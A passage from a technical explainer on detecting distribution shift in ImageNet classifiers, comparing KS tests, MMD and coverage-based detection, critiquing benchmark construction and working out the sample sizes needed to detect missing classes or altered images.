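| Rotation | 4 | 4–12 | 3–15 | 4–14 |

The other two shifts replaced the test images with photographs from ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, two collections chosen to fool classifiers.

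The strongest adversarial change shifts each pixel by 0.0005, probably on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary image file stores only 256 brightness levels, and this change is about an eighth of the step between them, so saving the image would round it away. An attacker could use these changes only by altering the pixel values after the software had loaded the image.

### Shifts that the experiment left out

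Bar-Shalom and colleagues did not vary the class proportions, although Lipton and colleagues had developed black-box detection for that kind of shift. ImageNet-A changes these proportions as a side effect, because it covers only 200 of the thousand classes, but it also changes the images drastically, so we can't tell from its results which change the detector responded to.

Every image in a shifted window was altered or foreign. The experiment therefore doesn't cover a fault that affects one camera in ten, a case that Rabanser and colleagues found hard even on small images in 2019. The windows were also drawn at random, so they didn't include runs of similar frames or gradual changes. The experiment didn't test hard labels, which matters to an owner whose supplier returns nothing else.

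### KS tests on softmax outputs still work in large windows

The study's main measure is AUROC, here for whole windows and in percentages, so 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. These are the scores for ResNet50 over the whole set of shifts:

| What the test compared | Test | 10 images | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs | KS | 61 | 73 | 87 | 89 | 94 | 99 | 100 |
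| Softmax outputs | MMD | 54 | 62 | 73 | 73 | 79 | 83 | 85 |
| Embeddings | KS | 72 | 68 | 81 | 75 | 76 | 84 | 86 |
| Embeddings | MMD | 75 | 79 | 87 | 83 | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| Top score | t-test | 56 | 72 | 71 | 77 | 84 | 87 | 88 |
| Entropy | t-test | 64 | 73 | 74 | 80 | 84 | 87 | 90 |

With 100 or more images, KS tests on softmax outputs did best of these six, as they had overall on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With ten images they were close to chance.

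Separate results for four of the shifts show how much the average hides. Each cell gives the AUROC of KS tests on softmax outputs, followed by that of MMD on embeddings:

| Shift | 10 images | 50 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| ImageNet-O | 62 / 96 | 98 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| FGSM, second-weakest | 32 / 61 | 64 / 72 | 72 / 63 | 80 / 63 | 100 / 70 |
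| Zooming out to 90% | 42 / 57 | 61 / 68 | 71 / 37 | 91 / 28 | 100 / 18 |

The mild zoom is the most encouraging case for the KS tests. It lowered ResNet50's accuracy by less than two percentage points, yet the tests scored 91 with 200 images. Few owners would call so small a loss harmful, though, so they might not want an alarm for it.

Small differences between these scores mean little. If each split supplied one shifted and one unshifted window, a score near 50 for a single shift would have a standard error of about 11 points. The published scores do vary by such amounts. On ImageNet-O, the t-test on top scores scored 62 with ten images and 31 with twenty, though a larger window should not make the shift harder to detect. Averages over all the shifts vary less, but they also fall occasionally as windows grow.

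### AUROC and detection rates measure different things

The 89 for 100 ImageNet images is an AUROC, and the 47% that the same kind of detector achieved on MNIST and CIFAR-10 is a detection rate, so the higher number doesn't show that ImageNet is easier. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 50, but a detection rate of only 5% when its false-alarm rate is 5%.

If the detection scores of shifted and unshifted windows follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 89 corresponds to a detection rate of about 54% at 5% false alarms, and an AUROC of 61 to only 11%. This conversion fails for AUROCs averaged over several shifts. For example, a detector that always catches half of the shifts and is at chance on the rest has an average AUROC of 75 and an average detection rate of about 52%. A detector with an AUROC of 75 on every shift would detect only about 25% under the same bell-curve assumption.

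AUROC also depends only on how the detector ranks windows, not on the alarm threshold, so it stays the same if every p-value is ten times too small. An owner who raised an alarm whenever the p-value fell below 5% would then get far too many false alarms, even if the AUROC were excellent. The correction for a thousand tests doesn't affect the ranking either, although it makes a fixed 5% threshold much harder to reach. Unlike the ImageNet experiment, the 2019 average includes partly altered windows and removed classes.

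Bar-Shalom and colleagues also report the false-alarm rate at a threshold low enough to catch 95% of shifted windows, which is closer to what an owner needs. For KS tests on ResNet50's softmax outputs, the rate is 67% with windows of ten images, 29% with 100, 14% with 200, 4% with 500 and 0.9% with 1,000. The detector therefore needs several hundred images to catch 95% of shifted windows with few false alarms.

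### How researchers selected ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O

The two natural collections come from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019). Both contain unedited photographs that the researchers selected from a much larger pool by running a ResNet-50 on it. The two selection rules were almost opposite, and they largely determine how well a detector scores.

ImageNet-A contains 7,500 pictures of ordinary ImageNet classes that classifiers mislabel. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded images from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo for 200 classes and ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each. They deleted an image if the networks classified any crop correctly, or if either gave more than 15% of its score to the correct class. They then limited how often the same misclassification could appear and picked clear images by hand. They started with 81,413 pictures of dragonflies.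 The networks' filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated misclassifications left 1,452, and they picked 80 of those by hand.

A newly trained ResNet-50 got only 2.17% of ImageNet-A right, whereas people get about 90%. A shift that severe is easy to detect. With ten images, five of the six detectors above had an AUROC of 100 on ResNet-50, and KS tests on embeddings had 98. We can't rank the detectors from these results, or infer much about ordinary hard images. Only 11% of the downloaded dragonfly pictures passed the networks' filter. An unfiltered batch would contain many pictures that the classifier gets right, so the classifier's outputs would differ much less from those on the reference set.

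ImageNet-O contains 2,000 images of things outside ImageNet's standard thousand classes. Hendrycks and colleagues started with ImageNet-22K, which has many more classes, removed everything in the standard thousand, and kept images that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of those classes with a high score. One example is a *Tyrannosaurus*, which resembles the *Triceratops* in ImageNet. Selecting for high scores removed the out-of-class images that would have been easiest to detect from the network's confidence.

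On ResNet50, the t-test on top scores reached a perfect 100 on ImageNet-A with ten images, but only 42 on ImageNet-O with 1,000. The filter had selected ImageNet-O images by top score, so the average top score was a poor indicator of shift. Softmax outputs would probably do better on randomly chosen foreign images, many of which would receive lower confidence scores.

The ResNet50 in the detection study was probably not one of the networks used for the filtering. Its accuracy matches that of a newer version, which Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.a1_in1k* lists as 80.38% at the usual image size. That version was trained with a different loss function, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The filtering still matters for it, because networks that weren't used in the selection also misclassified most of the selected images. Hendrycks and colleagues measured 6.1% accuracy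 on ImageNet-A for the larger ResNet-152 and 19.0% for a small vision transformer. The effect is likely to be weaker for networks that weren't used in the selection, but how much weaker is unknown.

ViT-T has a further problem on ImageNet-O. Its entry in timm, Hugging Face's *vit_tiny_patch16_224.augreg_in21k_ft_in1k* (2022), lists ImageNet-21k, another name for the large collection, among its datasets. If Bar-Shalom and colleagues used those weights, the network may have trained on the images that were supposed to be foreign to it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that training on the large collection makes ImageNet-O trivial. The effect on ViT-T's overall score is limited because ImageNet-O is only one of 18 shifts. If all the shifts have equal weight, raising one from chance to perfect detection adds less than three points.

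### Where embeddings do better

With ten images from ImageNet-O, MMD on ResNet50's embeddings scored 96, KS tests on embeddings 85 and KS tests on softmax outputs 62. This fits how ImageNet-O was built. Images of a *Tyrannosaurus* and a *Triceratops* may produce almost the same softmax output, because the classifier has no better class for the *Tyrannosaurus*, even though their embeddings differ.

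The advantage helps an owner who needs a quick warning about foreign objects and has access to the embeddings. It shrinks as windows grow, because KS tests on softmax outputs already reach 98 with 50 images.

The embeddings were nearly useless for detecting the mild zoom. MMD's score fell from 57 with ten images to 18 with 1,000, far below chance, so the zoomed windows usually resembled the reference set more than the unshifted ones did. Bar-Shalom and colleagues don't explain this. Random variation may account for some of it if there were only about 15 windows of each kind, but the result is no evidence that MMD detected the zoom.

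MMD also had only 1,000 reference images, compared with up to 49,000 for the KS tests. With windows of 100, this raises the chance variation by only about 5% over an unlimited reference set, which is too little to explain why MMD on softmax outputs scored 73 there and KS tests 89. With windows of 1,000, the increase is about 41%, which makes the comparison unfair to MMD. Raising the cap to 10,000 reference images would have removed most of this disadvantage.

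### Does detection need a stronger network?

Rabanser and colleagues used a ResNet-18 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Bar-Shalom and colleagues write in their introduction that KS tests are also very effective on ImageNet "when a stronger model is used (ResNet50 vs ResNet18)". An owner could take this to mean that a weak classifier is unsuitable for detecting shift on large images.

The comparison behind the remark changes the network and the dataset together. There is no ResNet-18 among the ImageNet networks, so the study can't show that one would have failed. It does include a weaker network, however. MMClassification's *Model Zoo Summary*, a table of results from another open-source library, gives ResNet-18 an accuracy of 69.9% on ImageNet, almost five percentage points above the MobileNetV3-S in the detection study. If detection needed a strong network, MobileNetV3-S should have done badly. These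 are the AUROC scores for KS tests on softmax outputs:

| Network | Accuracy | 10 images | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80.4% | 61 | 73 | 87 | 89 | 94 | 99 | 100 |
| ViT-T | 75.5% | 62 | 85 | 82 | 90 | 88 | 95 | 98 |
| MobileNetV3-S | 65.2% | 71 | 84 | 89 | 92 | 95 | 96 | 100 |

The least accurate network scored higher than ResNet50 at every window size up to 200 images, and ResNet50 was ahead only at 500. The three-point lead at 100 images could easily be chance, but the leads of 10 and 11 points in the smallest windows are less likely to be.

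One reason may be that the alterations affected the weaker network more. Averaged over the 16 alterations, ResNet50 lost 10 percentage points of accuracy and MobileNetV3-S lost 13.5. When an alteration affects a network more, the network's outputs usually change more, which helps the detector. This can't be the whole explanation, because ViT-T lost 17.5 points and did not have the best scores.

Lipton and colleagues' finding that better classifiers give more powerful tests still holds, but it concerns changes in class proportions. Under noise or rotation, a good classifier's predictions stay the same, so a detector that relies on them has less evidence of the shift. Testing this would require comparing a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 on the same ImageNet windows under both kinds of shift.

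### Coverage-based detection step by step

Bar-Shalom and colleagues' own method comes from selective prediction, in which a classifier gives no answer when its confidence is below a threshold. Its coverage is the share of images it does answer. If the threshold is set so that coverage is one half on the source images, and coverage then falls to a third on a large window of new images, the distribution of images has probably shifted.

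Before deployment, the owner prepares the detector as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the reference set and give each image a confidence score. Bar-Shalom and colleagues use one minus the entropy of the softmax output.
2. Choose ten target coverages, evenly spread from 10% up to, but not including, 100%.
3. For each target, search for a confidence threshold at which a cautious lower estimate of the source distribution's coverage roughly equals the target.
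4. Store the ten thresholds with their lower estimates, which are called coverage bounds.

The lower estimate allows for the fact that the reference set is only a sample. Suppose a share $\hat c$ of the $n$ reference images exceeds the threshold. The bound $b$ is the smallest true coverage that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n\hat c}\binom{n}{i}b^i(1-b)^{n-i}\le 1-\delta'$$

The left side is the probability of accepting at most $n\hat c$ images if the true coverage were $b$. At any lower $b$, a count as high as the observed one would be very unlikely. The search for each threshold takes about $\log_2 n$ steps, so the method divides an overall error probability of 1% among them. With 49,000 reference images there are 16 steps, so $\delta'$ is about 0.0006. To guarantee 50% coverage, the threshold must accept about 50.7% of the reference images.

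In deployment, the detector works with the window alone:

1. Compute the confidence of each image.
2. For each of the ten thresholds, find the share of images that exceed it.
3. Wherever this share is below the bound, record the shortfall, and record zero everywhere else.
4. Average the ten values to get the violation score.
5. Use a t-test to decide whether the score is greater than zero, and raise an alarm if the p-value is below the significance level.

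With $\hat c_j$ for the window's coverage at threshold $j$ and $b_j$ for its bound, the violation score is

$$V=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\max(b_j-\hat c_j,\,0)$$

For example, if the window falls short by 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04 at three thresholds and meets the other seven bounds, $V$ is 0.02.

### Results of coverage-based detection

These are the method's AUROC scores over all the shifts:

| Network | 10 images | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
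|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78 | 88 | 95 | 93 | 97 | 98 | 100 |
| ViT-T | 89 | 91 | 94 | 95 | 97 | 98 | 99 |
| MobileNetV3-S | 80 | 80 | 94 | 94 | 95 | 97 | 99 |

Coverage-based detection outperformed KS tests most in small windows. With 50 images, it led by eight points on ResNet50, five on MobileNetV3-S and 12 on ViT-T. From 500 images upwards, the two methods were practically equal. The lead also depended on the shift. On ResNet50 with 200 images, coverage-based detection scored 99 and KS tests 80 for the weak FGSM attack, but KS tests scored 91 and coverage-based detection 76 for the mild zoom.

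The method and the t-test on entropy both reduce each softmax output to its entropy, but with 50 images from ImageNet-O the method scored 99 and the t-test 41. Bar-Shalom and colleagues explain the gap with one window of 1,000 ImageNet-O images. The window met the bound at 90% coverage but fell short of bounds at lower coverages, by the most near 40%. It therefore had too few very confident images but no excess of very uncertain ones, a change that can leave average entropy almost the same. The way ImageNet-O was selected may have caused this pattern, since images with low confidence were removed.

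A KS test on the single entropy score would also compare the whole distribution, without a correction for a thousand tests. The comparisons did not include this test, so the improvement may not come from the coverage bounds. An owner could run this simpler test with any standard statistics library.

The shifts also suited the method, which detects only a fall in confidence, because they all make images harder to classify. If one class became more common and the classifier was as confident about it as about the others, $V$ would hardly change, but KS tests on class scores could detect the difference. Bar-Shalom and colleagues provide a version that also flags unusually high confidence, though they did not encounter this in their experiments. That version would still miss a change in the proportions of classes about which the classifier is equally confident.

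Other settings made little difference as long as the detector used several coverages, but it did markedly worse with only one. The main comparison used ten coverages and a 1% error probability, which were also the best settings tried on ResNet50, so a small part of the method's lead there may come from tuning.

### The bound does not cover a small window

Bar-Shalom and colleagues state correctly on their conference poster that the bound is a lower limit on true coverage, the share of the entire source distribution that the classifier would accept. The coverage of a particular window varies around true coverage by chance, and it varies a lot in a small window. It therefore doesn't follow from the bound, as they claim it does, that an unshifted window is "highly unlikely to violate the bound" and should have a violation score of zero.

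For the 50% bound, the true coverage at the threshold is about 50.7%, so an unshifted window of 100 images contains about 51 accepted images on average, with a standard deviation of five. It will contain fewer than 50 about 40% of the time and 50 or fewer about 48% of the time, so it breaks the bound nearly half the time without any shift. A window of 1,000 still breaks it about a third of the time. Reducing the probability to 1% would require a window of roughly 25,000 images.

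With ten bounds, about four in five unshifted windows of 100 images would break at least one. The violation score is then positive even without a shift, and the t-test determines whether it is large enough to indicate one. The test also treats the ten results for each image as independent, so it counts 100 images as 1,000 observations. If a window happens to include a few more uncertain images than usual, those images lower the coverage at many thresholds at once, and the test overestimates the strength of the evidence for a shift.

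At a nominal level of 5%, a rough calculation from the published formulas gives a false-alarm rate of about 20% or more for windows of 100 images and about 10% or more for windows of 1,000. The released code may differ from the formulas, so an owner should measure the rate rather than rely on this estimate.

These problems don't invalidate the AUROC scores, which depend only on whether shifted windows score higher than unshifted ones. The violation score may measure shift well even though its p-value is wrong. The owner can discard the p-value and set the threshold for $V$ from unshifted windows, as with the KS tests.

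### What the study reports on false alarms

Bar-Shalom and colleagues list a case without shift as a check for false alarms, but they don't report how often any detector raises an alarm on unshifted windows at a fixed significance level. They do show one unshifted window of 1,000 images, in which coverage stayed slightly above all ten bounds, but one example isn't enough to establish a false alarm rate, especially for smaller windows.

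The published false-alarm rates are measured at the threshold that catches 95% of shifted windows. On ResNet50, coverage-based detection has a false-alarm rate of 84% with ten images per window, 17% with 50, 20% with 100, 10% with 200, 7% with 500 and 0.9% with 1,000. With ten images, its AUROC is 78, yet this threshold flags most unshifted windows. On ViT-T, the AUROC with ten images is higher, at 89, but the false-alarm rate is still 56%. The method can therefore rank small windows well but raise too many false alarms to be used on each one.

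### How much the difference in speed matters

For a window of ten images, coverage-based detection took 0.000519 seconds, and KS tests on softmax outputs took 97.1 seconds with the simulated reference set of a million images. Bar-Shalom and colleagues describe this ratio, about 187,000, as five orders of magnitude. Their running-time formula suggests that the KS tests would take about four seconds for the 49,000 images in the detection experiments.

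The comparison excludes the time that coverage-based detection takes to process its reference set, because the owner does this only once. The KS tests would have the same advantage if the owner sorted their reference scores in advance. Sorting a million scores for each of a thousand classes takes roughly 20 billion comparisons. Looking up ten new scores per class in the sorted lists takes about 200,000, so the time should fall from 97 seconds to milliseconds. The test result would be the same, because the largest gap between the two curves always occurs at one of the window's scores.

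The sorted lists would fill about four gigabytes. Storing only 1,000 evenly spaced points of each class's curve would reduce this to four megabytes and change the measured gap by at most about 0.001. Coverage-based detection still needs far less memory because it stores only ten thresholds and ten bounds.

Cutting a few more milliseconds would rarely matter, because the classifier has to process the images anyway. Hugging Face lists 3,461 images per second for the ResNet50 that Bar-Shalom and colleagues probably used, so ten images take about three milliseconds at that rate. A clinic that tests one window a day could tolerate even the original 97 seconds. The published difference matters to a service that checks a continuous stream of small windows with standard software. That service could either switch to coverage-based detection or store the sorted scores.

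## Work out which results carry over from ten classes to a thousand

KS tests on softmax outputs still detected shift on ImageNet, but that experiment had no case in which the only change was that some classes became rarer. The KS threshold is enough to predict how a test of that case would turn out. The sample sizes below are new calculations from that threshold, not published results, and are checked against the detection rates that Rabanser and colleagues measured in 2019.

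### From a gap between curves to a sample size

With $n$ reference images and $m$ images in the window, the effective sample size is

$$N = \frac{nm}{n+m}$$

The effective sample size is always less than the size of the smaller sample. For example, a reference set of 10,000 and a window of 100 give an effective sample size of 99.

Suppose a shift moves one class's cumulative score curve by a true gap $D$. Setting the alarm threshold equal to $D$ and solving for $N$ gives

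$$N = \frac{\ln(2C/\alpha)}{2D^2}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $\alpha$ the overall significance level, here 5%. A gap half as large needs four times as many images. At this sample size the detector still misses such a shift about half the time.

With ten equally common classes and an almost perfect classifier, the "airplane" score is close to one on a tenth of the images and close to zero on the rest. If every airplane disappears from the window, the curve moves by 0.10. If half disappear, airplanes fall from 10% to 5.3% (5/95) of the images, and if a tenth disappear, they fall only to 9.1%.

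| Share of the class removed | Gap | Effective images needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.10 | 300 |
| Half | 0.047 | 1,300 |
| A tenth | 0.009 | 36,000 |

### The calculation roughly matches the 2019 results

Rabanser and colleagues removed the same three shares of one class and published a detection rate averaged over all three. Their reference set had 10,000 images. The predictions here leave out false alarms.

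| Images in the window | Effective sample | Gap needed | Predicted rate | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 196 | 0.124 | 0% | 7% |
| 500 | 476 | 0.079 | 33% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 909 | 0.057 | 37% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.024 | 67% | 70% |

With 200 images, the gap needed to raise an alarm is larger than any of the three shifts can produce. The published 7% is two alarms in 30 runs, about what false alarms alone would give. With 500 images, the detector should catch the complete removal and miss the other two shifts. With 1,000, it should also catch the half removal about one time in ten, when chance pushes the gap over the threshold. With 10,000, it should catch the half removal every time.

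The published 33% comes from only 30 runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 19% to 51%, so the match is probably this close partly by chance. Still, the calculation gets the pattern right. It also supports the suspicion that the 70% at 10,000 images is an average over cases where detection is nearly certain and cases where it almost always fails.

### One class in a thousand

Moving to a thousand classes has two effects, one much larger than the other. The smaller comes from the Bonferroni correction, which now divides the significance level by 1,000 instead of 10. This raises the sample size needed to detect a given gap by a factor of about 1.8.

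Having a thousand classes also shrinks the gap itself. Each class is only 0.1% of the images, so removing one entirely moves its curve by about 0.001. To detect a gap that small, the detector needs an effective sample of about 5.3 million, but splitting ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into two equal halves gives only 12,500. A larger reference set can't make up the difference, because the window alone would still have to contain more than five million images.

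The calculation treats each score as close to zero or one, but real softmax outputs are less extreme. A classifier that sees a terrier usually gives some probability to other terrier breeds. This doesn't help detect the loss of a single class, because the window then differs from the source only by the missing 0.1% of images, and no score's curve can move by more than about 0.001. It can help a great deal when similar classes disappear together. Suppose a hundred of the classes are dog breeds and all dogs disappear. If each breed's score is slightly raised on dogs of other breeds, each of those hundred curves could move by up to 0.10.

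Part of the problem is that the KS test is insensitive near the ends of the curve. Counting hard labels class by class needs far fewer images. With 35,000 reference images and a window of 15,000, a perfect classifier should predict a given class about 35 times in the reference set and 15 times in the window. The probability that the window contains none by chance is about 0.000004, well below the threshold of 0.00005 after correcting for a thousand tests. But if a fifth of the predictions of each class are wrong, as ResNet50's accuracy of 80% suggests, the classifier will still predict a class sometimes after its images have gone. Even splitting all 50,000 images equally between the reference set and the window would then usually be insufficient to detect the missing class.

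### Changes in confidence remain detectable

Noise or blur can affect nearly every image, so adding classes doesn't shrink the gap in the same way. Most of the thousand scores are tiny on any one image, but the KS test compares ranks, so a rise from 0.00001 to 0.0001 can count as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

Suppose the "zebra" score exceeds some tiny value on 50% of source images and on 60% of noisy ones. Detecting this gap of 0.10 takes about 530 effective images with a thousand tests and 300 with ten. This fits the results of Bar-Shalom and colleagues, whose KS tests were close to perfect on ResNet50 with windows of 500 or more.

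The 2019 finding that altered images can be detected from softmax outputs carries over to a thousand classes much better than the finding that a missing class can be. Removing one of CIFAR-10's ten classes is equivalent to removing about a hundred of ImageNet's thousand, so an owner comparing the two datasets should remove that many.

### Group the classes before testing

An owner can recover much of the lost sensitivity by adding up the softmax scores of related classes and testing the totals. For example, if dogs rise from 10% to 15% of the images and are spread evenly over a hundred breeds, each breed rises only from 0.10% to 0.15%.

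If the classifier gives nearly all its score to a single breed for each image, each breed's curve moves by 0.0005, and a KS test on separate breeds needs about 21 million effective images. If it spreads its scores widely over all breeds, the curves could move by as much as 0.05, and 2,100 effective images might be enough. The owner is unlikely to know where the classifier falls between these extremes. When the thousand classes are merged into ten groups, the total "dog" score moves by about 0.05 in both cases, and about 1,200 effective images are enough.

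Grouping doesn't help with the single missing class. It also hides exchanges within a group, such as poodles replacing terriers. The owner can run grouped and separate tests together, giving each set half of the significance level. This raises the sample size needed by about 12% for the grouped tests and 7% for the separate ones, which seems worthwhile.

The owner has to choose the groups before looking at the window, or the p-values will be too small. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns, which offers ready-made groups, but these need checking by hand. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, point out that WordNet does not place "cattle" under "herbivore", for example. Many owners would do better to group classes by consequence, such as putting together all the diagnoses that lead to the same treatment.

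### Why the chi-squared test fails with one image per class

A window of 1,000 images contains about 100 predictions per class on CIFAR-10 but only one per class on ImageNet. If an ImageNet class is never predicted in the window, it adds $(0-1)^2/1 = 1$ to the chi-squared statistic. An average class adds about 1 by chance, so a missing class hardly changes the statistic.

With a thousand classes, the statistic averages 999 when there is no shift, with a standard deviation of about 45, and the 5% threshold is about 1,074. A missing class has to raise the statistic by about 75 to reach that threshold, which takes about 75,000 effective images, compared with about 70 for ten equally common classes.

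Sparse counts can also cause false alarms if some classes are rarer than others. If a class has an expected count of 0.1, a single image of it adds $(1-0.1)^2/0.1 = 8.1$ to the test statistic. A class with many expected images contributes that much by chance in only about one window in 200, but one window in ten contains at least one image of the rare class. If 200 of the thousand classes were this rare, the false-alarm rate at a nominal 5% would be roughly 10%, assuming a very large reference set. Computing the p-value by reshuffling corrects the false-alarm rate but doesn't make the test more sensitive to a missing class.

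Grouping also helps with hard labels. To detect the rise in dogs from 10% to 15%, the test needs about 2,700 effective images with a thousand separate labels, but about 280 with ten groups. A clinic or company whose supplier returns only hard labels can therefore still monitor broad changes in the class mix.

### Match the strength of the shift

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ in more than the number of classes. ImageNet's images are larger, the classifiers differ in accuracy and training, and the experimenters chose different alterations. Any of these differences could make a shift easier or harder to detect.

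Noise shows how misleading a shared label can be. A standard deviation of 1 was the weakest noise in the 2019 study and the strongest in the ImageNet study. These are the accuracies that Bar-Shalom and colleagues measured, in per cent:

| Noise | ResNet50 | MobileNetV3-S | ViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4 | 65.2 | 75.5 |
| 0.1 | 79.0 | 62.8 | 71.8 |
| 0.3 | 74.6 | 55.1 | 50.9 |
| 0.5 | 68.6 | 42.6 | 22.3 |
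| 1 | 46.1 | 13.8 | 0.6 |

At the strongest setting, ResNet50 still classifies almost half of the images correctly, while ViT-T is close to guessing. Detecting the shift from ViT-T's outputs is therefore much easier, even though the setting has the same name.

ResNet50 and ViT-T may not have received the same noise. The standard settings in timm divide pixel values by about 0.23 for ResNet50 and 0.5 for ViT-T before the network processes them. If the experimenters added noise after this step, a noise value of 1 would equal about 57 brightness levels out of 255 for ResNet50 and about 128 for ViT-T. For comparison, the strongest noise in 2019 was probably 100 levels.

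Resolution also complicates the comparison. An object that fills a 224 × 224 image covers 49 times as many pixels as the same object at 32 × 32. If a network averages over the object, independent noise of the same strength per pixel shrinks seven times as much in the larger image. This argument is rough, since networks do more than average, but it suggests that equal noise per pixel is a milder alteration on ImageNet.

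One remedy is to match alterations by how much they lower accuracy. Noise of 0.5 lowers ResNet50's accuracy by 11.8 points, and noise of 0.3 lowers MobileNetV3-S's by 10.2. ViT-T would need noise between 0.1 and 0.3 for a similar drop, since its accuracy falls by 3.7 points at 0.1 and by 24.6 at 0.3. Even within one network, a stronger alteration doesn't always lower accuracy more. ResNet50 lost 12.1 points when the images were rotated by 20 degrees but only 10.3 at 25 degrees.

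Matching shifts by accuracy loss works for an owner who wants to know whether a detector catches equally harmful shifts on both datasets. If the owner wants to know what a particular camera fault would do, the physical fault should stay the same on both, because the accuracy loss is part of the answer. Matching by accuracy also can't be used for a change in class proportions, which may not reduce accuracy, so the natural measure there is the share of images affected.

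An owner can separate some of these factors with little extra work. One test is to sum ResNet50's thousand scores into ten groups and run both detectors on the same windows. The images, the network and the alteration stay the same, so any difference comes from the number of classes. To study resolution, the owner can shrink every image in the reference set and the window to 32 × 32 and enlarge it again. Ideally, the owner would first retrain the network on such images, because otherwise its accuracy changes along with the resolution.

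### What per-image benchmarks add

Researchers in per-image out-of-distribution detection have done more work on moving from small to large datasets. Yang and colleagues warn that results on MNIST and CIFAR can differ substantially from those in larger settings. But some apparent effects of scale come from faulty test sets.

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common collections that are supposed to contain nothing from ImageNet's thousand classes. Leaving out unclear cases, they found these shares of images that did contain a known class:

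| Collection | Share with a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |

Some errors come from overlapping labels, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Others come from objects in the background. In one photograph of a desert road, a vision transformer correctly and confidently recognised a pole, which the benchmark counts as a mistake. The weaker ResNet-50 failed to recognise the pole and had low confidence, so the benchmark counted the image as correctly detected out-of-distribution data. Rankings on such data can therefore penalise larger networks for recognising objects better.

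Bitterwolf and colleagues responded with NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked each image by hand. Many of the eleven methods they tested had trouble consistently beating the plain top softmax score. They also made simple synthetic images like those a broken camera might produce, and surprisingly many detectors did poorly on them, including some that did well on natural photographs.

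NINCO draws on several sources, so its images may differ from ImageNet's in style as well as in content, and a detector could exploit that. Yang and colleagues therefore took 31,807 images of 637 new classes from ImageNet's larger collection. They spent 20 hours choosing classes and six hours on a final review. If the review covered every image, each got less than a second, so background objects are probably more common in this set than in NINCO. Because the two sets have opposite weaknesses, the agreement between their results is more convincing.

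On this new set, the gains of newer methods almost disappeared. The figures are average AUROCs over 13 networks, in per cent:

| Method | OpenImage-O | New classes from ImageNet's own collection |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax score | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| Largest raw class score | 87.9 | 80.5 |
| ViM, which also uses the embedding | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| ASH-B, which simplifies the embedding first | 90.1 | 79.5 |
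| Distance to the nearest training embeddings | 76.0 | 59.3 |

The best of the nine methods beat the top softmax score by less than a point. Most of the newer methods also reacted more strongly than it did to changes in style. In one example, the classifier was still correct and 98% confident after an ostrich picture was zoomed in, but ViM's score for the picture went from higher than 99% of the new-class images to higher than only 62% of them. That sensitivity may be useful to an owner who wants to detect every change in the images, but it causes needless alarms for one who cares about errors. The top softmax score was the best method at separating correct predictions from wrong ones.

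Detection scores also depend on how strong the shift is. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted images from ImageNet's larger collection into eight levels by how far their content was from the thousand known classes, and separately into eight levels by how far their style was. Most methods scored nearly 40 AUROC points higher on the images most distant in content than on the least distant. This gap is much larger than the differences between the better methods, so two benchmarks can give different results simply because one contains more distant images.

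Differences in style had little effect in that experiment, which seems to contradict Yang and colleagues' results. The results probably differ because the collection contains few drastic changes of style, as Long and colleagues note, whereas Yang and colleagues used sketches, artworks and corrupted photographs. When Long and colleagues generated images in styles such as papercut, several methods began to flag images with strong changes of style as foreign. The levels depend on distances computed with CLIP, so another model might sort the images differently.

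Nearly all of these comparisons used networks trained on ImageNet. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the type of pretraining had a strong effect, which fits the 2025 results with DINOv2 and CLIP. The ranking of methods may therefore change with newer encoders.

### How far this applies to windows

A per-image method has to give foreign images more extreme scores than familiar ones, while a window test needs only a difference between the two distributions of scores, in either direction. The AUROC sets a minimum for that difference. If the AUROC, written as a fraction, is $A$, the two cumulative curves must be at least $|A-0.5|$ apart at some point.

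The top softmax score's AUROC of 79.8% on the new ImageNet classes thus implies a gap of at least 0.298. A KS test on that one score needs no correction for multiple tests and would reach its threshold with about 21 effective images. Raising the AUROC by less than one point would reduce that number by only one or two. The distance to the nearest embeddings has an AUROC of 59.3%, so a test on it would need about 210 effective images. A method that performs poorly on single images can therefore still detect a shift in a moderately sized window made up entirely of images from new classes.

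These figures assume that every image in the window is foreign. If only a tenth are, the guaranteed gap for the top score falls to about 0.03 and the sample needed rises to about 2,100. The test must also compare whole distributions, since a t-test on the top score can fail even in large windows, as it did on ImageNet-O.

Known classes in a test set distort the results less when a detector judges windows of images rather than single images. If a single image is wrongly labeled "foreign", a correct verdict counts as an error. But a window of ImageNet-O images still comes from a different distribution, even if a fifth of them show known classes. If that fifth resembled the reference set, the gap would shrink by 20% and the detector would need about 1.6 times as many images. ImageNet-O's faults therefore don't justify dismissing the window results, though they may make detection look slightly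 harder than it is.

Per-image benchmarks can't test the calculation about missing classes, because a change in the proportions of known classes involves no foreign images. Testing it would take an experiment on ImageNet itself. The dog example would be a good place to start, since the calculation predicts that grouped KS tests will detect that shift about half the time with a window of roughly 1,200 images.

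## Test on natural shifts and field data

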